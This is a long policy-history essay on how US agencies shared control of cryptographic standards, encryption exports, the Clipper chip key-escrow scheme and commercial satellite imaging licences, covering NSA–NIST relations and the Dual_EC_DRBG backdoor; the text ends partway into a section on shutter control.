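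Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, said in 1994 that his team had known about the attack twenty years earlier, had designed the tables to withstand it and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. The National Research Council credits some of this strength to the NSA's suggestions, while Coppersmith gives IBM more of the credit. Either way, the NSA helped to produce a cipher that resisted sophisticated attacks but was weak against brute force, and the agency's internal history describes its aim in much the same terms. For a few years this would have suited the NSA very well, because only a rich and determined opponent could have broken DES. NBS could not have discovered any of this on its own.

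Meanwhile, university researchers were making discoveries that the NSA did not control. The most important was public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. The AEC had a statute that made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone wrote it down, but the NSA had nothing comparable for ciphers. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) quotes the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, complaining that the government had too little power over cryptography outside government.

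The NSA tried to gain influence over cryptography research by paying for it. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, co-inventor of the RSA public-key method, applied to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, for a grant that included some work on cryptography. The NSA offered to take over all federal funding of unclassified research in the field, which would have allowed it to review every proposal for secrets. The White House decided that both agencies should continue to fund the research. Researchers agreed to show the NSA their papers voluntarily before publication, and by 1982 they had submitted twenty-five without problems.

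NBS resisted the NSA less. In June 1982 it invited proposals for a public-key standard, then abandoned the project at the NSA's request. *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's technology research office, reports that a classified GAO investigation established this.

### From NBS to the NSA and back, 1984–87

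On 17 September 1984 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). It made the NSA's director the "national manager" for the security of government computers and telecommunications, with power to review and approve all security standards. The directive covered sensitive unclassified information as well as secrets. A committee chaired by an assistant secretary of defense, with representatives from 12 defence and intelligence agencies and 10 civilian ones, would set policy. The privacy group EPIC's page *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes a memo in which Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive and removed NBS from the work.

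GAO had surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and found that all were vulnerable and only two had adequate staff training, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987). But GAO doubted that Defense should be in charge of fixing the problem. In testimony summarised in GAO's *Computer Security Research and Training Act of 1985*, it objected that responsibilities were not clearly divided and that Defense treated cost as secondary when deciding how much protection a system needed. A benefits office that followed Defense's advice might spend far more on security than its files justified.

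In October 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a further directive that defined "sensitive" information to include almost anything related to the government's economic, agricultural or technological interests. Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of NBS, told Congress that it covered all data "that anyone would spend money on". The president of the company behind Nexis, a commercial database of news and public documents, feared that the NSA would restrict what it could sell. The NSA had also announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and promote sealed hardware with secret ciphers instead. This alarmed the banks that had just bought DES equipment. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the directive in March 1987 while Congress was considering a bill to return authority to NBS.

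General William Odom, the NSA's director, argued that the bill would make NBS duplicate work his agency was already doing. Kammer thought the two agencies would complement each other, but conceded that the NSA had technical skills that NBS lacked and was unlikely to acquire. Others proposed having the NSA write the technical guidelines and requiring NBS to use them. The House Committee on Government Operations rejected this idea because nearly all the current research was technical, so NBS would have kept its title but handled only administrative rules and the physical security of computer rooms.

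In December 1987 Congress passed the Computer Security Act, which made NBS responsible for security standards for sensitive unclassified information in federal computers and left the NSA in charge of classified systems. NBS had to draw on the NSA's guidelines only to the extent that NBS found them suitable. The president could overrule a standard but could not delegate that power, and had to notify two committees of Congress and publish the decision. Congress also created an advisory board with members from industry and at least one from the NSA. In 1988 NBS became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and renewed DES.

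### The 1989 memorandum

The law settled who had jurisdiction, but NIST still needed the NSA's help. In late March 1989 Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, signed a memorandum of understanding with Vice-Admiral William Studeman, the NSA's director (The Christian Science Monitor, *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information*, 1989). It set up a technical working group with three members from each agency. Before NIST made anything public, the group would review all security techniques NIST planned to develop for sensitive information, to check that they were consistent with national security.

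If a NIST researcher wanted to begin work on a new cipher and the NSA's three members objected, NIST's three members could not outvote them. If the agencies still disagreed after 60 days, either could take the matter to the secretaries of commerce and defense, and from there it could go through the National Security Council to the president. NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved.

This last provision gave the NSA a practical veto. Unlike the export licensing procedure, which set short deadlines for objections and appeals, the memorandum let a disagreement continue while the project remained stopped. The NSA could therefore block a project by waiting, while Commerce had to persuade its secretary to use influence at the White House on an obscure technical project. The public would probably not hear about the dispute, because the review came before NIST announced anything.

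Six weeks later, Socolar (1989) gave Congress GAO's view in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*. He said the memorandum appeared to give the NSA more than the consultative role Congress had intended. It also gave a president a way to stop a standard early without notifying Congress. NIST answered that the group reviewed proposed research, not finished standards. Socolar replied that the NSA could then delay research that NIST considered worthwhile. He also objected to a clause under which NIST would accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without evaluating the systems again.

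The agencies wrote a letter of clarification in December 1989 but left the memorandum unchanged. Five years later the Office of Technology Assessment concluded, much as Socolar had, that negotiations between the agencies' staffs could delay, change or end a NIST project without the notice and oversight that the law required. Officials at both agencies disagreed. They pointed out that nobody had ever used the Act's provision for appeal to the president, and took this as a sign that the agencies worked well together. But the appeal would also likely go unused if the NSA could stop a proposal long before it reached the president.

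An early test came in 1989, when NIST reopened work on the public-key standard that NBS had dropped in 1982. NIST's members of the working group preferred RSA, a method that could encrypt messages, exchange keys and produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a document and that nobody has altered it. GAO found from NIST memoranda that the agencies dropped RSA in favour of a method that was developed with NSA funding and could only produce signatures. The NSA's wishes were not the only reason, because RSA was patented and NIST wanted a royalty-free standard. The NSA said that the released papers gave an incomplete picture of the discussions.

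NIST published the proposal in 1991 and, after criticism that it was too weak, raised the maximum key size from 512 bits to 1,024. The standard appeared in May 1994, twelve years after the first attempt. By then, much of industry had settled on RSA. The working group also helped develop the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that let the government keep a copy of the key.

### Why the NSA wanted to be consulted early

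The NSA had a better case for the memorandum than its critics sometimes acknowledged. Clinton Brooks argued that the appeal in the Act came too late for cryptography, because if the NSA had to wait until NIST published a proposed standard, the technique would already be public and no president could make it secret again. NSA reviewers told the Office of Technology Assessment that some techniques could defeat police wiretaps and foreign intelligence gathering, and that NIST needed to know this before "the damage was done". NIST agreed that the concerns were compelling.

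This argument is strongest for a technique that nobody outside government knows. It applies poorly to RSA, which its inventors had described publicly in the 1970s. Keeping RSA out of a federal standard could slow its adoption, which may have been useful to an intelligence agency, but it could not make the method secret again.

Some of the NSA's work also made NIST's standards safer. The agency designed the Secure Hash Standard of 1993, a method for reducing a file to a short fingerprint, and then asked NIST to replace it because of a flaw it did not describe. NIST issued a slightly altered version in 1995. In 1998, French researchers published an attack on the original that did not work on the replacement. As with DES, the public could not judge the NSA's advice until academics had caught up.

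NIST could have judged more of this advice itself with a larger staff. Susan Landau, a scholar of encryption policy, puts the NSA's unclassified computer security programme around 1987 at 300 people and $40 million. The civilian programme had 16 people and an appropriation of $1.1 million. Congress gave NIST more money after the Act, but not on the same scale, as the figures from the Office of Technology Assessment show:

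| Fiscal year | Appropriation for computer security at NBS/NIST | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $1.1 million | 16 |
| 1988 | $1.0 million | 17 |
| 1989 | $2.7 million | 33 |
| 1991 | $3.3 million | 37 |
| 1993 | $3.9 million | 35 |
| 1995 | $4.5 million | 38 (estimate) |

From 1990, other agencies supplied 30 to 40 per cent of the programme's total funding. Most of this money came from Defense, so the department whose influence Congress had wanted to limit was helping to pay for the civilian alternative.

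Authority remained contested in the 1990s. A presidential directive of July 1990 confined the NSA's management role to national security systems, in line with the Computer Security Act. In 1994 President Clinton created a Security Policy Board, which, according to EPIC, recommended putting all government computer security under the NSA. That did not happen. A 2002 law replaced the Act but still required NIST to consult the NSA. NIST's programme was still small enough that its advisory board, by then called ISPAB, reviewed its funding and reported that it needed adequate money to do the work Congress had authorised.

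### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST's dependence on the NSA did the most damage through a method for generating random numbers. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, and an attacker who can predict those numbers doesn't need to search for the key. Computers usually start with a short secret value and expand it into a long sequence that looks random. In June 2006 NIST published four approved methods for doing this, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

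Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together to give other points on it, and multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. The multiplication is easy, but finding the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step the generator held a secret number s. It calculated s × Q and released most of that point's horizontal coordinate as its random output. It then calculated s × P, whose horizontal coordinate became the next secret number.

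Whoever chose the two points could have chosen them so that P = d × Q, and kept the number d. That person could collect one block of output, which lacked only 16 bits of the coordinate, and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to recover the point s × Q. Multiplying that point by d gives d × s × Q, which equals s × P and reveals the generator's next secret number. The attacker could then predict everything the generator produced, including new keys, while the output would look normal to anyone without d.

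NIST had warning of this before it adopted the method. In 2004, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked a contractor on the project where Q came from. The contractor replied that it was in essence a public key for some random private key, that the NSA had rejected another way of generating it, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. The standard later included instructions for users to generate their own points, but it also supplied the NSA's, and most users had little reason to change them.

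Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly demonstrated the possible back door in 2007 but did not accuse anyone of using it. NIST left the method in place for another six years, although it was much slower than the other three. In September 2013, *The New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the agency had put a back door in the standard. NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG within days and removed it from its draft of the revised standard in April 2014. Reuters had meanwhile reported that the NSA paid RSA Security, a leading encryption company, $10 million under a contract that made the method the default in one of its products. The company denied knowingly weakening anything.

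Nobody has publicly produced d, so the evidence that the NSA kept it is strong but circumstantial. Even if the NSA did not keep d, the design was dangerous because anyone able to replace Q with a point of their own could use the back door. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, disclosed that someone had tampered with the code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with a different Q, and the intruder had replaced that point with another, probably to read customers' traffic.

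The NSA's director of research, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop its support after the 2007 demonstration was "regrettable". He did not say whether the agency had built a back door. The NSA had earlier told PRIVACY Forum that it knew of no weaknesses in DES or the signature standard when properly used. Such assurances were harder to accept after 2013, even when true.

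### The 2014 review and open competitions

NIST asked its main outside advisory committee to review how it made cryptographic standards. The committee consulted seven experts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, and reported in July 2014. It advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, keep better records of its decisions and explain where each part of a standard came from. It said NIST could keep asking the NSA for advice but needed enough expertise to assess that advice and, if necessary, reject it. The committee also suggested revisiting the legal requirement to consult the NSA if that requirement got in the way of good standards. The committee's point about expertise also applies to CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, which works alongside the NSA too.

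The committee favoured open competitions, which NIST had run before. In 1997 NIST had invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement for DES. Fifteen teams entered, published their designs and spent three years trying to break one another's. NIST chose a Belgian entry, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001, with keys of at least 128 bits. The NSA contributed technical analysis and in 2003 approved the cipher for classified information. A competition for a new hash function drew 64 entries and ended in 2012. Another, for public-key methods meant to withstand quantum computers, began in 2016 and led to three standards in August 2024.

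In a competition, NIST gets expert criticism, much of it free, from rivals motivated to find flaws. It no longer has to take one adviser's word for a design whose reasons are secret. But NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG five years after the first competition ended, so having a better method did not stop the agency from using a worse one for a less prominent standard. NIST also still makes the final choice itself, partly based on private conversations. In 2022 Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had entered the quantum competition, sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA.

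## Encryption exports and wiretapping: State, Commerce, the NSA and the FBI

NIST could choose a cipher for federal computers, but the State Department decided whether a company could sell that cipher abroad, because encryption was on the Munitions List. Soldiers, diplomats and spies had long been the main users of good ciphers. The list covered any device or program that could keep information secret, whatever the customer planned to use it for. Until 1983 every export of cryptography needed its own State Department licence.

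State normally sent applications to the Defense Department and the NSA for review. Froomkin's *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996) attributes primary responsibility for the policy to the NSA, although State was the lead agency. The NSA exerted much of its influence before a company had formally applied. The National Research Council found that the NSA usually finished its reviews within a few weeks of receiving an application, but had often already spent a long time discussing with the company how the product needed to change. Companies counted those discussions as part of the wait. One company had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software with its foreign offices, although officials had told it the request would be a "rubber stamp".

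Companies preferred to have their products on Commerce's list because Commerce had a deadline, needed specific grounds to refuse a licence and had to consider what foreign firms were selling. State could refuse a licence on very general grounds, take as long as it liked and ignore foreign availability, and no court could review its decision. State also decided which list a product belonged on, so it could keep products under its own stricter rules.

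In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market programs could move to Commerce's list if they used either of two named ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. The National Research Council could find no technical basis for that number and thought it was probably a political compromise. State published the detailed conditions in a newsletter, which meant it could change them without asking for public comment.

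### One weak product or two versions

Americans could legally use any encryption within the United States, but the export rules still affected what they could buy, as a software company planning a new email program in 1995 would have found.

Suppose the company wants to use 128-bit keys and half its customers are abroad, which was about average for the American industry. State will almost certainly refuse a licence for 128 bits. The company could sell only in the United States and lose half its market, or it could make a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. Changing the key length costs little, but the company would then have to market, manufacture and support two products. Its foreign customers would know they were getting the weak one. Its American customers would also have to use weak encryption when writing to, say, a German supplier, because the supplier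 could get only the weak version. The easiest choice is to sell the 40-bit version everywhere.

Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module, which American users could replace with a stronger one if they took the trouble. Netscape made two versions of its web browser. The one sold in American shops offered 128-bit keys, while the one on the internet was limited to 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the download, so they got weak encryption even though Netscape had gone to the expense of making a strong version.

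A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used one $83,000 graphics computer to test more than 830,000 keys a second. Trying them all at that speed would have taken 15 days, but the student found the right one in eight. A year later someone broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

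### The Clipper chip

The FBI's concern was wiretapping. A court can authorise agents to listen to a suspect's telephone, but they learn little if the call is encrypted. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES, the first such product marketed by a major company. In a classified report from the same year, quoted in Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the FBI wanted the public to have strong encryption that police could decrypt in real time, and wanted to prohibit any other kind.

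On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which was meant to give the FBI the first part of this without a ban. The NSA supplied its cipher, Skipjack, which had an 80-bit key and was considerably stronger than DES. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. If a suspect called her accountant and both had Clipper telephones, it would work like this:

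1. The manufacturer has already given each chip a serial number and a secret key of its own. NIST holds one half of a copy of that key, and an office in the Treasury Department holds the other.
2. The two chips agree on a temporary key, which encrypts this call only.
3. Each chip sends the other a block of data called the law enforcement access field. To make it, the chip encrypts the temporary key with its own secret key, adds its serial number and a checksum (a short number for detecting errors), and encrypts everything again with a "family key" that all Clipper chips share. A chip will not start the call until it receives a valid field.
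4. An FBI agent with a wiretap order records the call. A special device containing the family key reveals the serial number of the suspect's chip.
5. The agent sends that number and proof of legal authority to NIST and the Treasury. With both halves of the chip's key, the agent can recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

Neither NIST nor the Treasury could decrypt a call alone. But an agent who had obtained a chip's key could also use it to decrypt all of the suspect's later calls. The safeguards also depended on the administration's commitment to them because, as Froomkin points out, Congress had not authorised the system and the government could rewrite its procedures at any time.

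The administration had no power to make anyone use Clipper, so it tried to create a market. Federal agencies would buy Clipper telephones in large numbers, which would lower the price, and people who wanted to talk securely to the government would need the same equipment. NIST asked for public comments, and nearly all the written ones opposed the plan, but it adopted the standard anyway in February 1994.

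A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the access field. Its checksum was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values. A patient user could try random fields until one passed the check. The call would then have Skipjack's full protection, and an agent who tried to decrypt the field would get nonsense.

Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*, call Blaze's discovery Clipper's "final death blow". Jarvis and Martin doubt it, because the administration continued to promote key escrow for three more years and none of the eleven people they interviewed considered the flaw decisive. The flaw probably embarrassed the chip's supporters, but customers who disliked the government holding a key would, if anything, have welcomed a way round it. Clipper's larger problem was that hardly anyone wanted to buy a privacy device to which the government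 held a key. Key escrow did better where the government was the customer, and in 1995 the Defense Department specified 750,000 encryption cards with a related chip for its messaging system.

The administration then proposed leaving the keys with private companies. Under its 1995 plan, firms could export software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved escrow agent held a copy of the keys. The software also had to block communication with products that had no escrow, which would have made it useless for reaching most existing customers. A business that wanted to hold its own keys would have needed an employee with a security clearance. By 1996 officials were calling the idea "key recovery" and advertising it as a service for people who lost their keys.

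### Where the NSA and the FBI parted

The NSA and the FBI both benefited from weak encryption in ordinary products. The FBI had no role in running the export rules at first, but it told the National Research Council in 1995 that the rules might well have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States.

The NSA's targets were abroad, and it could tolerate a lot of strong encryption as long as the big companies did not build it into everything. Stewart Baker, its general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency expected small firms' programs to contain mistakes it could exploit. This was one reason it was not too worried about Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), Philip Zimmermann's free program, which customs officials investigated him for exporting. Another was that most people found PGP too difficult to use.

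Export controls could never fully solve the FBI's problem, because the people it investigated inside the United States could legally use any encryption they could get. In September 1997 its director, Louis Freeh, told a Senate subcommittee that companies should have to build key recovery into every encryption product made in or imported into the country. Vice President Al Gore said afterwards that this was the FBI's opinion and that the administration's policy had not changed.

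The FBI also had to present its evidence in court, where a defendant might ask how agents had read a message, while an intelligence agency can usually keep its methods secret. In 1999 Clinton sent Congress a bill that would have let law enforcement keep its decryption techniques secret at trial, but no member introduced it.

The agencies also disagreed about what would happen if American companies lost the market. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, thought that foreigners would buy encryption from someone, and that it was better for them to buy an American product the government knew something about than a Russian or Israeli one. That reasoning should appeal to an intelligence agency, but it does little to help a detective who needs to read a suspect's email the same day. Reinsch recalled that the FBI's director "never understood" the argument.

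### Commerce takes over, with conditions

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from State's list to Commerce's, leaving products designed for military use with State. He cited the growing civilian use of encryption and its importance to the economy in a White House memorandum, *Encryption Export Policy* (1996). Exporters had wanted Commerce in charge for years, but Clinton removed most of the advantages of the move first.

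Executive Order 13026, Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), found that encryption exports could harm national security even if foreign companies sold comparable products. It added that the facts about foreign availability were too secret to discuss in public or in court. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products but no longer had to. The accompanying memorandum required each new product to undergo case-by-case review at first, for every destination, and to pass both the national security and the foreign policy tests in export law. If Congress passed a new export law that did not allow adequate controls, encryption would return to the Munitions List where the law permitted.

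The order also treated encryption software as a product because of what the code could do, not because of any information it conveyed. Posting such code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it unless the owner took precautions. The distinction between software as a tool and software as information became relevant again in June 2026, when the government applied an export order to AI models.

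State gave up the lead on encryption exports, but every department that had worried about encryption could still object. State, Defense, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could review applications. The NSA had no vote of its own, but it belongs to the Defense Department, which had one. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI and had worried most about wiretaps, gained the right to review applications and a vote on the committees that settled disputes.

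Commerce then used its licences to pursue something close to the FBI's goal. Companies could export products of any key length if the products included key recovery. For two years they could also export 56-bit products without key recovery, provided they promised to develop it and showed progress every six months. A company that fell behind could lose its permission to export.

In the 1998 fiscal year, Commerce approved 1,575 of 1,753 encryption applications, denied 13 and returned the rest without action, according to *Encryption (Section 742.15)* by the Bureau of Export Administration, Commerce's licensing office. Under State, many firms had never applied for products they expected the government to refuse, and Commerce's low denial rate doesn't show whether that was still happening.

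### How a disagreement reached the president

Encryption now came under the same ninety-day appeals procedure that Executive Order 12981, Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), set out for other dual-use exports. The order also specifies who decides at each stage and how senior an objector has to be, and these rules affect the balance between departments at least as much as the deadlines do.

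Suppose that in 1997 a company wants to sell 56-bit software to a Brazilian insurer and has no plans for key recovery. Commerce would approve the sale, but Justice objects and gives its legal reasons by the deadline. The case goes to the Operating Committee, where officials from the departments discuss it but do not vote. The chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, then decides alone.

If the chair approves the sale, a Senate-confirmed official must sign any appeal from Justice. A committee of assistant secretaries then decides by majority vote. For encryption, the committee had six voting members, from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy, Justice and the arms control agency. If Justice loses again, the Attorney General has to write to the Secretary of Commerce, who chairs a board of the department heads. The board also votes, and the losing side can write to the president.

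Commerce is therefore strongest at the first stage, where its own appointee decides, and weaker further up, where it has one vote in six. An objector may have a better chance on appeal, but an FBI official would have to persuade the Attorney General to use time and goodwill on a sale to a Brazilian insurer. That would discourage most appeals over single sales. Commerce would also be reluctant to appeal if its officials expected the security departments to outvote them on anything important. The exporter could not sue under the order, because it created no rights enforceable against the government.

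### Why the rules loosened

In September 1998 the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. A year later it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length after a technical review, and it issued the rules on 14 January 2000. Exporters could sell retail products without a licence to any non-government customer outside seven countries that the United States listed as supporting terrorism. They still had to file reports and get a licence for most sales to foreign governments.

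Companies had argued for years that the controls were pointless because encryption was available from foreign firms. A 1997 survey counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries, and a June 1999 survey found more than 800 from 35 countries, including at least 167 that used strong encryption. These counts made foreign competition look stronger than it was. The National Research Council read some of the manuals and found a British product that accepted a one-character key and an Israeli one with a "super-password" known to the vendor. The NSA was worried about encryption sold as part of popular software, and few foreign firms sold that kind. In its report on 1998, Commerce still called claims of widespread availability inaccurate.

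But the controls were easy to get round. In March 1998 an American company, Network Associates, arranged for a Swiss firm to write its own version of PGP from a printed book, because the controls stopped the company from exporting the software but did not apply to the book. Cases like this made it more believable that American firms would eventually lose customers, even if they had not lost many so far. Nobody knew how large the loss would be, since the National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100.

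Industry pressure was probably the main reason key escrow ended. Jarvis and Martin interviewed former officials, company representatives and campaigners in 2021, and most of those who ranked the causes credited companies' fear of losing foreign markets. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the White House's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Richard George of the NSA disagreed and gave more weight to the courts and public anger about privacy. Eleven people's memories after more than twenty years are limited evidence, and some of the interviewees had been lobbyists with an interest in claiming credit. But their account fits the events of 1997, when the European Commission rejected key escrow and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it. After that, American products with escrow would have been hard to sell even to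 allies.

Jarvis and Martin give Congress little weight in explaining the end of key escrow in about 1997, but Congress seems to have mattered more to the export decision of 1999. By then, 257 members, well over half the House, had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The bill was not certain to pass, because five committees had approved five versions, two of which gave the president more power to restrict exports. Still, the administration had good reason to make its own concessions before Congress imposed others. It announced the new policy about two months after the last committees finished with the bill.

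The courts had a narrower effect. Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who would sue NIST in 2022, sued the State Department in 1995 for the right to publish a short encryption program without a licence. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code, the form in which programmers write software, is speech under the First Amendment. That December she ruled that State's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. She also ruled against Commerce's new rules in August 1997, and an appeals court upheld that decision in May 1999. The court then granted the government a rehearing, so the appeals ruling never became final.

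Other judges had ruled the opposite way. Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a disk containing code from a book that was already on sale abroad. State allowed the book to be exported but not the disk, and in 1996 a judge in Washington dismissed his complaint. McConnell could not remember these cases ever being important in the policy papers for the president. The litigation best explains one part of the new rules, the exemption for source code that people publish without charging royalties. It is hard to see why a lawsuit about an academic's program would have led the government to let Microsoft export its products as well.

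In 1996, the National Research Council's report recommended that the government relax export controls step by step and experiment with key escrow before promoting it, but the administration spent the next two years promoting it. The report's influence was gradual. It came from a respected outside body and argued that the country could debate the policy adequately without classified information, which made it harder for officials to end an argument by citing information they couldn't disclose.

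### Going dark

The FBI's problem returned in the 2010s as "going dark", its term for losing the ability to read communications that a court has allowed it to intercept. In September 2014 Apple and then Google announced that new phones would encrypt their contents by default. James Comey, the FBI's director, asked Congress to make companies keep a way in for investigators with a warrant. The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supported him, as Kehl and colleagues describe. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. It then found an outside firm that could do it, and the case ended without settling whether Apple could be forced to help.

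Jim Dempsey, a civil liberties lawyer involved in both debates, told Jarvis and Martin that inertia had favored the government in the 1990s but favored the companies by the 2010s. In the 1990s the export limits stayed in place until somebody removed them. By the 2010s strong encryption was already legal and widespread, so the companies won when Congress did nothing.

In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. A 1994 law requires carriers to make their networks open to lawful interception, so this was close to what critics of key escrow had warned about. That December the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the messaging company cannot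 read. The FBI also recommended encryption, but it asked for the "responsibly managed" kind, meaning encryption that still lets companies answer a court order.

Early in 2025 the press reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup protection from British customers. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand because it would have exposed Americans' data. Eleven years earlier, her office had supported Comey's request for access to encrypted data. By October, according to press reports, Britain had issued a new order limited to British users.

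## Commercial satellite imagery: a civilian licensor with security vetoes

In the 1990s, while officials were arguing over encryption exports, American companies were asking the government for permission to sell detailed satellite photographs. The government's own civilian Landsat satellites had a resolution of 30 metres, so each pixel covered a square of ground roughly 30 metres wide. That is good enough to map a forest but too coarse to show a lorry. The companies expected to reach one metre within a few years, which is sharp enough for a city to plan a road or for an army to count its enemy's aircraft.

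An American company that wants to operate an imaging satellite needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Commerce Department agency that forecasts the weather. The Outer Space Treaty requires countries to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so some agency had to be responsible for this. NOAA already ran weather satellites and had taken over Landsat from NASA in 1983. In 1984 Congress passed a law to privatise Landsat, but it was too restrictive for a commercial industry to develop. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 replaced that law and authorised the Secretary of Commerce to license private satellites, a job the secretary delegated to NOAA.

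Under the Act, the Secretary of Defense determines what conditions national security requires, and the Secretary of State determines what conditions foreign policy and international obligations require. Commerce, the lead agency, puts those conditions in the licence, so Defense and State have something close to a veto over the terms that matter most to a company.

Companies applied for licences soon after the Act passed. In March 1994 President Clinton ordered case-by-case review, with favourable treatment for systems no better than what foreign companies were selling or planning to sell. Vedda (2017) points out in *Updating National Policy on Commercial Remote Sensing* that this policy could have kept American firms permanently behind. In practice the government licensed optical satellites (those that take ordinary photographs) that were more advanced than foreign ones. Lockheed got a licence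 for its Ikonos satellite in April 1994. The first Ikonos failed at launch in 1999, but a backup reached orbit five months later and became the first commercial satellite with one-metre resolution.

### One application under the old and new rules

Suppose a company wants to sell radar images. A radar satellite sends out its own signal and records the echo, so it can work at night and through cloud. The company's engineers think they can reach a resolution of 0.3 metres.

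In 2018, the law gave Commerce 120 days to decide on a license application. Commerce sent copies to Defense, State, the Interior Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Under NOAA's *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems* (2006), these reviewers had 30 days to check that the application was complete, then about another 30 to recommend conditions, and they could ask for more time. The company had no right to know in advance what the conditions would be.

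If Defense wanted to limit the company to 0.5-metre imagery and Commerce thought this too strict, the dispute followed an escalation procedure set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Memorandum of Understanding* (2017). It went first to an operating committee chaired by a NOAA official, then to a committee of assistant secretaries, and then to a board of under secretaries. A department that disagreed with a decision had five working days to appeal to the next body, whose chair had eleven working days to draft a new licence. After that, the cabinet secretaries had to discuss the dispute. If they still disagreed, it went to the national security adviser and the science adviser in the White House, and finally to the president.

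This procedure resembles the one for general export licences, except that the higher committees for export licences vote. In satellite licensing, each chair had to include in the draft licence whatever conditions Defense or State had determined to be necessary. Commerce could remove the 0.5-metre limit only by persuading Defense or by taking a dispute about one company's radar to the White House. The licence was on hold in the meantime, so the company had a reason to accept the limit.

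The current procedure comes from NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), a rule that took effect in July 2020. Commerce has seven days to decide whether an application is complete and seven more to assign the satellite to one of three tiers. The tier depends on foreign availability, or more exactly on who already sells similar images:

| Tier | Who already sells similar images | Conditions | Can the government order it to stop? |
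|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign companies or others without a Commerce licence | The few that the law requires | No |
| 2 | Only American licence holders | The same, plus limits on photographing other satellites | Yes |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as Tier 2, plus possible temporary conditions | Yes |

Some foreign companies were selling radar images at 0.24 metres in 2020, so our company's 0.3-metre satellite would probably be in Tier 1. The company would get a licence within 60 days, with no limit on its radar. Commerce could refuse only if it had specific, credible evidence that the company would break the rules, and not on the grounds that the satellite was too good. If Commerce missed the deadline, the company could demand an answer within three days.

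Defense or State can object to the choice of tier, but the objection must come from an official at least as senior as an assistant secretary. A satellite can move to a lower tier when foreign companies catch up, and it does not move back if those companies later go out of business. In every tier, a 1996 law permanently bars American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those already available commercially. In May 2020 the resolution limit was two metres.

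If the engineers could reach a resolution of 0.1 metres, which nobody else sold, the satellite would be in Tier 3. Defense and State would have 21 days to propose temporary conditions, which last a year. Commerce can extend them twice, for a year each time. The Secretary of Defense or State must personally request any further extension.

In explaining the rule, NOAA promised that Commerce would "not simply impose" whatever Defense and State proposed, but would consider six questions, including whether the risk was specific and compelling and whether a milder measure would work. But *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires Commerce to "accept as final" Defense and State's determinations on all six. Commerce can still decide that a condition would be unlawful, and it can appeal. Defense therefore kept most of its power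 over new technology, although its conditions now expire.

### Shutter control and the Ikonos purchase

The government can also restrict a satellite after it is in orbit through shutter control, an order to licensed companies to stop photographing an area or stop selling the pictures. Clinton's 1994 directive provided for this power, which was controversial from the start. Companies worried about their business plans, and it raised questions about free speech.

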